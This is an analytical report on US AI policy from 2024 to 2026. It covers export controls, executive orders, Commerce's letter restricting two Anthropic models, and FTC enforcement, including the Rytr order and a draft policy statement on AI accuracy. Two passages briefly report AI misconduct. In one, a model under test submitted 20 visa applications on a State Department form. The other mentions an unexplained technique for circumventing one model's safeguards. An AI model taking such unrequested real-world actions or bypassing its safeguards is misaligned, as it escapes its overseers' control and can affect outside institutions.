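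Two agencies considered AI in political advertising. In July 2024 the FCC proposed, by 3 votes to 2, that broadcasters and cable and satellite operators ask whether political ads contained AI-generated content and tell audiences if they did. The FCC's power over broadcasters doesn't extend to websites, so the same ad could have run online without notice. The chair of the Federal Election Commission (FEC) complained that the plan intruded on his agency's jurisdiction. The FCC had not adopted a final rule by the November election, and in January 2025 Brendan Carr, who had voted against the proposal, became FCC chair.

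In 2023 Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to apply the agency's ban on fraudulently speaking for a rival candidate to AI fakes. In September 2024 the FEC declined to start a rulemaking and instead issued a short interpretation explaining that the ban already applies whatever technology the fraudster uses.

The FCC acted much faster when it only had to interpret a statute. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice. Less than three weeks later, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on robocalls, so callers need consent to use them. The ruling binds callers, but the FCC could settle only the question that the 1991 law covered.

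Agencies have shown little interest in trying again. A year after its leadership changed, the FTC still had "no appetite" for AI rules.

### The chip rule of January 2025

One Biden-era rule did take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It tightened controls on exports of advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some closed AI models (those whose developers keep the weights private). The bureau issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of civilian technology. The control on weights started at 10²⁶ training operations, the same threshold as in the 2024 proposal.

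BIS published it as an interim final rule on January 15, 2025, five days before the inauguration. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule had taken effect two days earlier, and most companies had to comply by May 15. Comments were due the same day, so most companies would have had to comply before BIS could respond to their comments.

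Companies never had to comply with the rule. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind it, arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from industry and US allies. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left its text in the regulations.

When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters did not know whether an older requirement still applied, a problem nobody seems to have intended. Since November 2023, they had needed a license to send advanced chips to a company based in China or with a Chinese parent, even if the chips were going to a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations, so exporters asked whether it had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS answered that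 the requirement had stayed in force throughout, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). For more than a year, exporters had lacked a plain answer about one of the main US controls on AI chips.

BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, 18 months after disowning it.

| Attempt | Borrowed law | Started | Ending | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers (Commerce) | Defense Production Act | Proposed September 2024 | Stalled | Too little time before a new president |
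| Conflicts of interest in investment technology (SEC) | Securities laws | Proposed July 2023 | Withdrawn June 2025 | Breadth, then new leadership |
| Labels on political ads (FCC) | Communications Act | Proposed July 2024 | No final rule before the chair changed | Split commission and too little time |
| AI fakes of candidates (FEC) | Campaign finance law | Petition in 2023 | No rulemaking; interpretation issued September 2024 | Agency thought existing law was enough |
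| AI Diffusion Rule (Commerce) | Export Control Reform Act | In effect January 2025 | Unenforced from May 2025; rescinded November 2026 | New president, industry and allied protest |

### A voluntary testing framework

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. That alarmed some federal officials and led the White House to back some safety measures after all, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

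The result was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It sets up a program under which the government can examine the most capable models before their release. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks to determine which models qualify, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The government asks developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before a wider release. Under a draft that the President refused to sign in May, it would have asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

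The order binds only federal agencies, many of which had 30 to 60 days to carry out their tasks (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty. One clause bars reading the testing section as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

### Commerce's letter to Anthropic

That clause covered only the testing section, and Commerce had other powers. On June 9 Anthropic launched two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12 it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop giving any foreign national, including its employees, access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic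 With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all its customers, including Americans.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these letters as fairly routine when they concern chips or chip-making equipment for a named Chinese customer. This one covered every foreign national, which was unprecedented.

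Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The only detailed public account of the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government appeared to be reacting to a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique exposed only minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government published nothing that would let an outsider check the company's account.

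The legal theory was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries but applied it to all foreigners. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Customers who question Fable 5 get answers but never see the model's weights or code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access isn't a release.

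Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of the original's answers. Harvard Law Review counters that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export regulations don't count handing over that version as a release. The comparison is persuasive, though distillation may be easier than reverse-engineering.

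A more conventional route would have been to add the model weights to the list of controlled items, where the AI Diffusion Rule had created a category for them. But in June 2026 Commerce could hardly rely on that rule, because BIS had promised a year earlier not to enforce it.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that a model's answers are information that the government may not restrict in this way. Three days later, Commerce let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). On June 30, after reviewing the security concerns, it lifted the 18-day-old controls on both models, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

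Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. Just Security observes that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through private letters to one company at a time.

### A reporting duty without a penalty

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. The administration calls AI "super intelligence."

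Ten days later the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, declared that all AI companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the declaration in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. In June, too, the administration had made a demand ten days after announcing voluntary cooperation.

Anthropic had told the State Department on October 8 that a model it was testing had filled in the department's public visa form. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. Officials processed none of them, and the model did not compromise any State Department system. The task force called incident reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

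It is unclear whether this binds anyone. A White House task force has no general power to command private companies, so the duty would need a statute. CISA still has not finished its cyber incident rule, even though Congress wrote a law for that purpose. The title of Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, suggests that people were questioning the October announcement within days. Companies may comply anyway, because they had seen in June what Commerce could do to a developer in an afternoon.

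By mid-October the task force was working to a 120-day timetable (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which would end in about mid-February 2027. It has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Because companies face no penalty for not reporting, a promise of leniency may be the strongest incentive the task force has.

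### Remote access to chips

The November 2026 rule is the most conventional of the year's measures and by far the most detailed. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent time on them in data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to close that gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, the day BIS published it, and people can comment until January 19, 2027.

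An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement continues after the sale, so if a data center in Europe takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying the chips, its owner must then get a license. BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports.

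BIS defined "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster warns that data centers count together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several buildings.

A willful export violation can bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines and bar a company from receiving US technology.

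Data centers that already serve such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". That deadline is 29 days after comments close, so a data center that objects to the threshold will have to apply for its license before it can expect BIS to change anything.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving the former chief executive of Nvidia. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security took the odd step of announcing, in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The White House still reviews export rules, but its review is unlikely to delay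 a rule it helped to write.

| Measure of 2026 | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | None |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 to June 30 | One company | Civil and criminal |
| Incident reporting, October 9 | All AI companies, according to the task force | None stated |
| Remote access rule, November 19 | Anyone exporting or transferring the covered chips | Civil and criminal |

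### Why export controls skip notice and comment

The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from notice and comment when it acts under the statute, in addition to the general exemption for military and foreign affairs. It also exempts those actions from the ordinary court review of agency decisions. Without the notice-and-comment exemption, a public proposal to restrict a chip would give foreign buyers months to stock up on it.

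Under the second exemption, an exporter can't ask a court to reject a BIS rule as arbitrary, as a carmaker can with a safety standard. It can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows, so the lawsuits and commentary over the Anthropic letter focused on the meaning of "export".

One part of the act does require a public comment period, as part of the process for identifying "emerging" technologies that need new controls. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited this part, but only its provision for interim controls, which can consist of a letter to one company. Developers might argue that such letters are for technologies that have already been through that process.

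Rules exempt from notice and comment can still be slow. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, then took 18 months to publish the replacement. The FTC took less time to move its rule on hidden fees from proposal to final text, even with comments and a hearing. The BIS delay was probably due to priorities and foreign policy, since the US also bargains over export controls on China in trade talks.

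### What the speed costs

An agency that can issue a rule overnight can drop it just as quickly. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule with an announcement, and nobody could use *State Farm* to make it justify the decision.

Other export rules have fared similarly. On September 30, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule for a year from November 10, after about six weeks in force. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The November rule moved back toward restriction. Companies building data centers meant to last a decade have faced four changes of direction in less than two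 years.

Some of this would have happened under any procedure, because the President changed and then relations with China changed. But the FTC's rule on hidden fees, which the agency can repeal only through a new rulemaking, also went through a change of president and remained in force.

The loss of scrutiny is harder to measure. The clearest example is the letter to Anthropic, which had a flaw that a short consultation would probably have caught. The government wanted to keep the models from foreign intelligence services, but the company could obey the order only by shutting out everyone. A day's discussion might have produced the "trusted partners" arrangement that Commerce reached two weeks later. But if the danger had been as grave as officials feared, even a day could have been too long, and an ordinary rulemaking would have been useless.

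### Who brings the evidence

Comments matter less if agencies only hear from the companies they regulate. Critics of AI policy have worried about this because the companies know the most about the technology and could overwhelm an agency with technical detail. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this concern on 40 federal AI proceedings at ten agencies, ranging from proposed rules to requests for information.

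The proceedings drew 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed short comments, appended reports and copies from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources commenters cited, and sorted these into research, legal materials, government documents and websites. In a sample that people had labeled by hand, the model found about four-fifths or more of the citations, and a similar share of the citations it extracted were correct.

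In comments of the same length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of the companies they represent, which suggests that companies leave the legal argument to their associations.

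Commenters also relied on very recent work. About 42 percent of their research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer-reviewed when the comment arrived. Counting each preprint once, 44 percent later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 commenters accounted for more than half of it, and only ten of the 38 were businesses.

Tran and colleagues conclude that industry does not capture regulators through comments alone. Their evidence only partly supports this. A company's advantage over an agency lies mostly in what it knows and hasn't published, such as its own test results, and counting citations can't detect that. Companies also have lobbyists and can testify to Congress, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge. Their sample includes only proceedings in which the agency later produced some response, often a report or guidance, so it shows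 little about fights over binding rules, where businesses have more reason to build a record for court.

Agencies also don't necessarily use the comments they receive. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where agencies cited a comment, they had not changed the rule's binding text in response. Love attributes this to agencies answering comments largely to protect themselves in court.

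Even so, the study helps in judging what export controls lose when BIS skips comments. A chipmaker can still call the department. Morrison Foerster advises its clients to consider raising concerns about the November rule directly or through trade associations, as well as in comments. A university laboratory that has tested the same chips or models usually has no such access, and it is the kind of commenter that brings the most published research. Skipping comments therefore probably removes more independent evidence than industry evidence. BIS will get comments on the November rule in January, but by then it will be defending a rule already in force.

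### A fixed threshold in a two-year rule

Speed matters more for AI than for most subjects. Suppose an agency had responded to Mythos Preview by proposing a safety rule in April 2026, and had finished it in two years, about the pace of the FTC's quickest Section 18 rules. The rule would take effect in April 2028. The proposal would presumably have dealt with models that find software flaws. Within two months, Anthropic had publicly released a model that it considered safe enough because of its safeguards, and it was arguing that competitors' models could find the same flaws as the demonstration had. By October the government was worrying about a model that had filled in visa forms, which the proposal would hardly have covered.

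Commerce's 10²⁶ threshold had a simpler weakness, which was that it stayed fixed while training runs grew. When Biden's order adopted it in 2023, no publicly known model had reached it. By early 2025, at least one model, xAI's Grok 3, had exceeded it, according to outside estimates.

A threshold based on computing power goes out of date for two reasons. Developers use more computing power for their largest models each year, and they also learn to get the same ability from less. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year while the computing power needed for any given ability falls to a third. If an agency set its threshold at the size of today's largest training run, then a year later the largest run would be four times the threshold, and a run a third of the threshold's size could produce a model as capable as today's largest.

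| Years after the agency picks the threshold | Operations in the largest training run | Operations needed to match the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5½ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10²³ |

When the rule becomes final after two years, a developer working at a tenth of the leaders' scale exceeds the threshold and must report, although the agency meant to cover only the leaders. A small company can also build a model as capable as the one that prompted the rule with a ninth of the computing power, without having to report. Raising the threshold sixteenfold would fix the first error but worsen the second, and cutting it to a ninth would do the reverse. The last row uses the EPA's average time for its rules on toxic air pollutants, by which point the threshold has almost no connection to what the agency wanted to regulate.

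Which direction of error matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If the agency wants to watch the most advanced models because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, and missing the small company is acceptable. If it wants to stop a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, the second column of operations matters, and a threshold based on computing power will fail more each year.

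The threshold in the November chip rule will also drift, reaching smaller installations as chips improve. By BIS's formula an H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold of 12 million units is roughly 760 H100s. With a chip twice as fast, 380 would be enough. This may suit BIS, since a Chinese developer can also do more with each faster chip. If it doesn't, BIS can change the number in another interim final rule. An agency that has to use notice and comment would need another year or two to make the same change, and changing a number written into a statute would take another act of Congress.

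Executive Order 14409 avoids the problem by testing what a model can do instead of counting the computation that went into it. The NSA can revise its benchmarks as models improve. But the benchmarks are classified, so outside researchers can't point out their flaws, and developers can't tell in advance exactly where the threshold is. This secrecy is tolerable while participation is voluntary. If an agency attached penalties to a secret test, it would invite the same objections to vague or unexplained pass marks that published rules have to survive in court.

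## Enforcement in place of rules

An agency without a rule for a new technology can still act against one company at a time under existing law. The FTC uses Section 5, which covers most businesses and names no technology. It can bring a Section 5 case without setting a computing threshold that will go out of date or proving that a practice is prevalent. In 2024 and 2025 the FTC brought cases against sellers of an AI weapons scanner, face recognition software, a "robot lawyer", a detector of AI-written text and a conversational AI product, according to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). The FTC accused each company of overstating what its product could do or what buyers could earn with it.

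### How a Section 5 case runs

An FTC memo on its powers (2025) quotes a statute that lets the agency investigate the "conduct, practices, and management" of almost any company. If its staff heard about the electronic locks that trapped families, and no lock rule existed, they would demand the maker's crash reports and emails. The commissioners would then vote on whether they had "reason to believe" that the maker had broken the law and whether a case would serve the public interest. The maker could fight the case, before an in-house judge or in federal court, or sign a consent order. Most companies sign because litigation can take years.

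When the FTC settles a case, it publishes the settlement, takes comments for 30 days and votes again. It did this with Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant, and *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes the terms. The final order came on December 16, 2024, 82 days after the announcement, while the FTC's rules on impersonation and hidden fees each took 26 months under Section 18. The 82 days don't include the investigation, however. Rytr had launched the feature the FTC objected to in April 2021, 41 months before the FTC announced its complaint.

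Because the terms come from bargaining, a consent order can require things that no law requires of anyone else. Rytr's order banned it from selling any service for generating customer reviews. The order was to last 20 years, and it also required the company to report to the FTC, keep records and give copies of the order to its managers. Other orders have required companies to hire outside assessors or delete algorithms trained on wrongly collected data. The lock maker might have to recall its locks and add a manual release.

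### Deception and unfairness

To prove *deception*, the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point, meaning one that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to show that the company actually fooled anyone. If the lock maker had advertised that its doors always open from the inside, the FTC could win by proving that they don't.

An *unfairness* claim doesn't require a false statement, but it is harder to prove. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

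Suppose the maker sold 100,000 locks, and a manual release would have added $4 to each, or $400,000. If the crashes trap 200 households, and each loses $5,000 in medical bills, repairs and missed work, the injury comes to $1 million. That is substantial, buyers couldn't avoid it because nothing on the box warned them, and the $400,000 they saved doesn't outweigh it. If the crashes had trapped only 20 households, the injury would be $100,000, and the maker could argue that cheaper locks were worth the risk. It could also win if it had printed clear instructions for a reset that frees the door. Real injuries are seldom this easy to price, so both sides have room to argue.

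### Why the first offense is usually free

Congress set civil penalties for violating an FTC order or rule, but not for violating Section 5 itself. The FTC's first case against a company therefore usually ends with a promise to stop. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 without paying a penalty, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A company can also face penalties for a practice it knows the FTC has condemned in a litigated case against someone else, but most cases end in consent orders, which don't count.

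This weakens deterrence. If the only consequence is an order, the lock maker keeps the $400,000 it saved. If a rule had required the release, the company could have faced a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation in 2025. If a court counted each lock as a violation, the maximum penalty for eight locks would exceed the savings, though courts often impose much less than the maximum.

Until 2021 the FTC could recover customers' money under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. That year, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender whom lower courts had ordered to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court held unanimously that an injunction doesn't include repayment. Section 13(b) had supplied the overwhelming majority of refunds in the FTC's fraud cases for forty years, according to the FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission*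 (2026). The agency accepts that the Court read the statute correctly and has asked Congress to change it. For now, it can recover money if a company broke a rule. Otherwise it must win an in-house case and then prove to a court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

An April 2026 settlement with Lindsay Automotive Group, a chain of car dealers, shows one way around the problem. The FTC and Maryland's attorney general accused Lindsay of advertising low prices and then charging most customers hundreds or thousands of dollars more. The FTC's vacated rule on car dealers covered similar conduct. More than $75 million in charges may qualify for refunds, which Maryland will administer along with the civil penalty. The settlement may be as good as a rule for Lindsay's customers, but it gives nothing to customers of other dealers, and the FTC may not always have a state as its partner.

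The FTC's strongest enforcement record is in telemarketing, where it already has a rule, so that record is better evidence for enforcing a rule than for doing without one. The agency has brought 175 cases over unwanted calls and collected nearly $400 million, and complaints have fallen by more than 52 percent since 2021. Enforcement may deserve only part of the credit for that decline, because phone companies have also become better at blocking such calls.

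### Settlements as a kind of common law

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, is the best-known defense of the FTC's approach. It argues that the agency's privacy settlements work much like court precedents. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and judges have decided few of the FTC's privacy cases because companies nearly always settle. But lawyers study each settlement and advise their clients accordingly. The FTC at first held companies to their own privacy policies, and over the years it moved toward more general standards, such as reasonable data security.

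Commissioner Melissa Holyoak's dissent from the Rytr order gives the claim some support. She wrote that private parties track settlements and may change how they act for fear of being next. She was warning that a mistaken settlement would discourage useful products across an industry, but she describes the same influence on other companies that Solove and Hartzog do.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because common law grows out of disputes that judges decide, and a settlement avoids that decision. Holyoak argued that the FTC should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject. A company may settle to avoid years of litigation, even if it would have won. Other companies then learn what terms the FTC can get a company to accept, which may differ from what the law requires.

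Other companies may also learn little from an order about whether their own products are legal. The Rytr order banned a service "dedicated to" writing reviews or advertised for it. Any general chatbot will also write a review on request, and chatbot makers had to guess whether that was legal. A rule would have to state which conduct it covers, and the makers could have asked about chatbots during the comment period.

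The current FTC defends enforcement differently, arguing that Congress created it as "a cop on the beat", not a rulemaker. That fairly describes the agency's early decades, but Congress expressly authorized it to write rules in 1975. In the same 2026 document, the FTC acknowledges that power and says that any necessary rules should be narrow. Its current preference for enforcement is one that later leaders can change.

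The FTC has good practical reasons to prefer enforcement to rulemaking. Like an auto safety recall, a Section 5 case can deal with a danger that nobody foresaw, and the FTC can fit the remedy to the facts. Bringing a case also avoids the risk of spending years on a rule that a court might vacate.

### The Rytr order

Rytr's writing assistant could produce 43 kinds of text, including customer reviews. A subscriber typed a few keywords and chose a tone, and the software wrote a detailed review. A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the reviews contained specific, important details unrelated to the user's input, so they would almost certainly be false. It counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews.

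The FTC claimed that offering the tool was unfair and that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. The second theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that put false wool labels on clothing and sold it to retailers who knew the truth.

Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, then the two Republican commissioners, dissented. They thought the injury was speculative because the complaint didn't identify any Rytr review that had been posted, and they said the majority had ignored the tool's benefits to honest customers who wanted help with a draft. Ferguson said that under the same theory, the makers of pencils, paper and printers would also be liable. He compared Rytr's tool to the video recorder, which the Supreme Court refused to treat as unlawful in 1984 because people could use it for legal purposes as well as for copying films.

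In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review all its orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22, 2025 the FTC, now under Ferguson, voted 2 to 0 to set aside the Rytr order, 371 days into its 20-year term. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action under that instruction.

The FTC's order against Rytr was easy to undo. The agency may set aside an order whenever it decides that the public interest requires it, according to its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The company normally gets 30 days to object, but Rytr had no objection and waived that period. Repealing a rule would have required a new rulemaking.

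Politics doesn't fully explain the reversal, because both dissenters had made the same arguments before the 2024 election. The FTC's original complaint was also weaker than it needed to be. Under the reasoning in the set-aside order, a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive. The earlier FTC might have used Rytr's own records to argue this, since a person who wrote an honest review every day would need 27 years to reach 10,000, but it didn't allege that Rytr knew. A judge would probably have exposed this gap if Rytr had fought the case, but Rytr settled, so the gap went untested until the FTC's majority changed.

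About 30 minutes after announcing the reversal, the FTC announced that it had sent warning letters to ten companies over possible violations of its Consumer Review Rule, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The FTC had adopted that rule against fake reviews in August 2024, four months before the Rytr order became final. The rule survived the change of administration and the order did not, but the rule's legal form may not be the reason. Ferguson had supported the rule, which passed unanimously, and had opposed the order.

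Lawyers now use the set-aside order itself as a guide. Reed Smith treats the order's list of situations in which a supplier can be liable as a roadmap for arguing against future cases. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the FTC will now want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. This fits Solove and Hartzog's description quite well, except that the FTC reversed the "precedent" within about a year.

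The FTC's cases against false claims about AI have lasted better. Ferguson voted for the case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", and the FTC finished the case against Workado under him. Workado had exaggerated the accuracy of its AI detector. Commissioners of both parties evidently agree that a company shouldn't lie about its product, but they disagree about when a product is itself unfair, and AI safety cases would often depend on that question.

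### A policy statement on AI accuracy

A policy statement falls between a rule and a single case, and the FTC also chose one for personalized pricing. A statement can lead to a rule. The FTC issued a statement on data breaches at health apps in 2021 and a rule on them in 2024, so it lost little by rescinding the statement in 2026.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that make developers alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC responded with a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it released on July 1 by a vote of 2 to 0.

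ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, explains the reasoning. AI companies lead people to expect the best output current technology can produce, and most users accept the answers without checking them. A company that designs a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective" may therefore be deceiving them. Federal law would then override any state law that required such a design. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example.

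The draft does not treat a model's honest mistakes as violations. It also exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. A company can avoid liability by prominently disclosing its other objectives.

Critics attacked almost every step:

- Accuracy has no natural baseline. Developers make a model useful through thousands of choices about training data and behavior, so there is no untouched version for them to distort. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and got three different lists, none of them wrong.
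- The draft treats the correction of bias as a loss of accuracy. Early face recognition worked well on white men and badly on many other people, and developers made it more accurate by correcting that. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes a similar objection on behalf of low-income consumers.
- Judging which answers are accurate enough would make the FTC a judge of speech. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 2004 the agency refused to act against Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman called that a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people, not a government agency".
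- A policy statement can't override state law, because it has no legal force of its own. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that the FTC cited no survey or complaint data about what users expect.

The theory would work in some cases. If a developer secretly trained a chatbot to recommend a sponsor's medicine over a better one, few people would deny that the developer had deceived its users, and nobody would need to define the "best" answer in general. The draft is much weaker on contested questions about fairness than on hidden motives of that kind. A later FTC could also use the same reasoning against a model's answers on vaccines or the climate, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn.

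The draft could also affect safety measures. A model that refuses to give accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus is serving an objective other than the user's. The exemptions for cybersecurity and unprotected speech don't clearly cover such refusals, since much scientific information is protected speech. The risk is probably small, because developers publish their usage policies and most users expect some refusals. Still, a developer would have to rely on the FTC choosing not to act, or on the agency judging its disclosure prominent enough.

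BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls it curious that the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement at all. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the agency doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December.

### Which AI safety failures Section 5 would reach

| Failure | Theory | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| A developer advertises safeguards that don't work | Deception | Good |
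| A developer breaks a published promise to test a model | Deception | Fair, if the promise mattered to customers |
| A chatbot injures its own users | Unfairness | Fair, with evidence of injury |
| A stranger uses a model in an attack | Unfairness, or means and instrumentalities | Poor |
| A model carries a small chance of catastrophe | Unfairness | Poor |
| A model is dangerous inside the laboratory before release | None that clearly fits | Very poor |

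False claims are the easiest case. Under Section 5, the FTC requires companies to have evidence for claims about their products before making them. A developer that advertised a model as blocking 99 percent of requests for help with weapons would therefore need tests to support the figure. A vaguer claim, such as that a model is "safe", is harder to disprove, and a developer can avoid this requirement by making no claims.

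The FTC's case against Evolv shows what to expect when enforcement takes the place of rules. Evolv sold AI scanners to schools, claiming they could detect weapons. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that an Evolv scanner had missed. Two years later the FTC sued and settled. The order barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it included no fine. That remedy may be tolerable for a scanner, but an AI developer whose product posed a catastrophic risk would have little to fear from it.

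The FTC's ability to enforce AI safety promises is less certain. It has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception, as it did with Flo Health. Many AI developers publish safety policies that say what they will test before releasing a model. If a developer skipped those tests, the FTC could argue that the developer had misled its customers. The developer would answer that customers don't choose a chatbot by reading its safety policy, so the promise wasn't material. That answer would be weaker if the customer were a hospital or bank that asked about testing before it bought. A developer could also avoid a deception claim by changing its policy before the release. Frequent enforcement would give every developer a reason to promise less.

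The FTC's reasoning in the Rytr reversal makes it hard for the agency to act against an AI developer when strangers misuse its model. A general AI model has many lawful uses, and under the FTC's 2025 view that alone prevents the agency from calling it inherently deceptive. The FTC could still act if the supplier knew that a customer would use the product to violate Section 5, but building a weapon for a terrorist attack is not such a violation.

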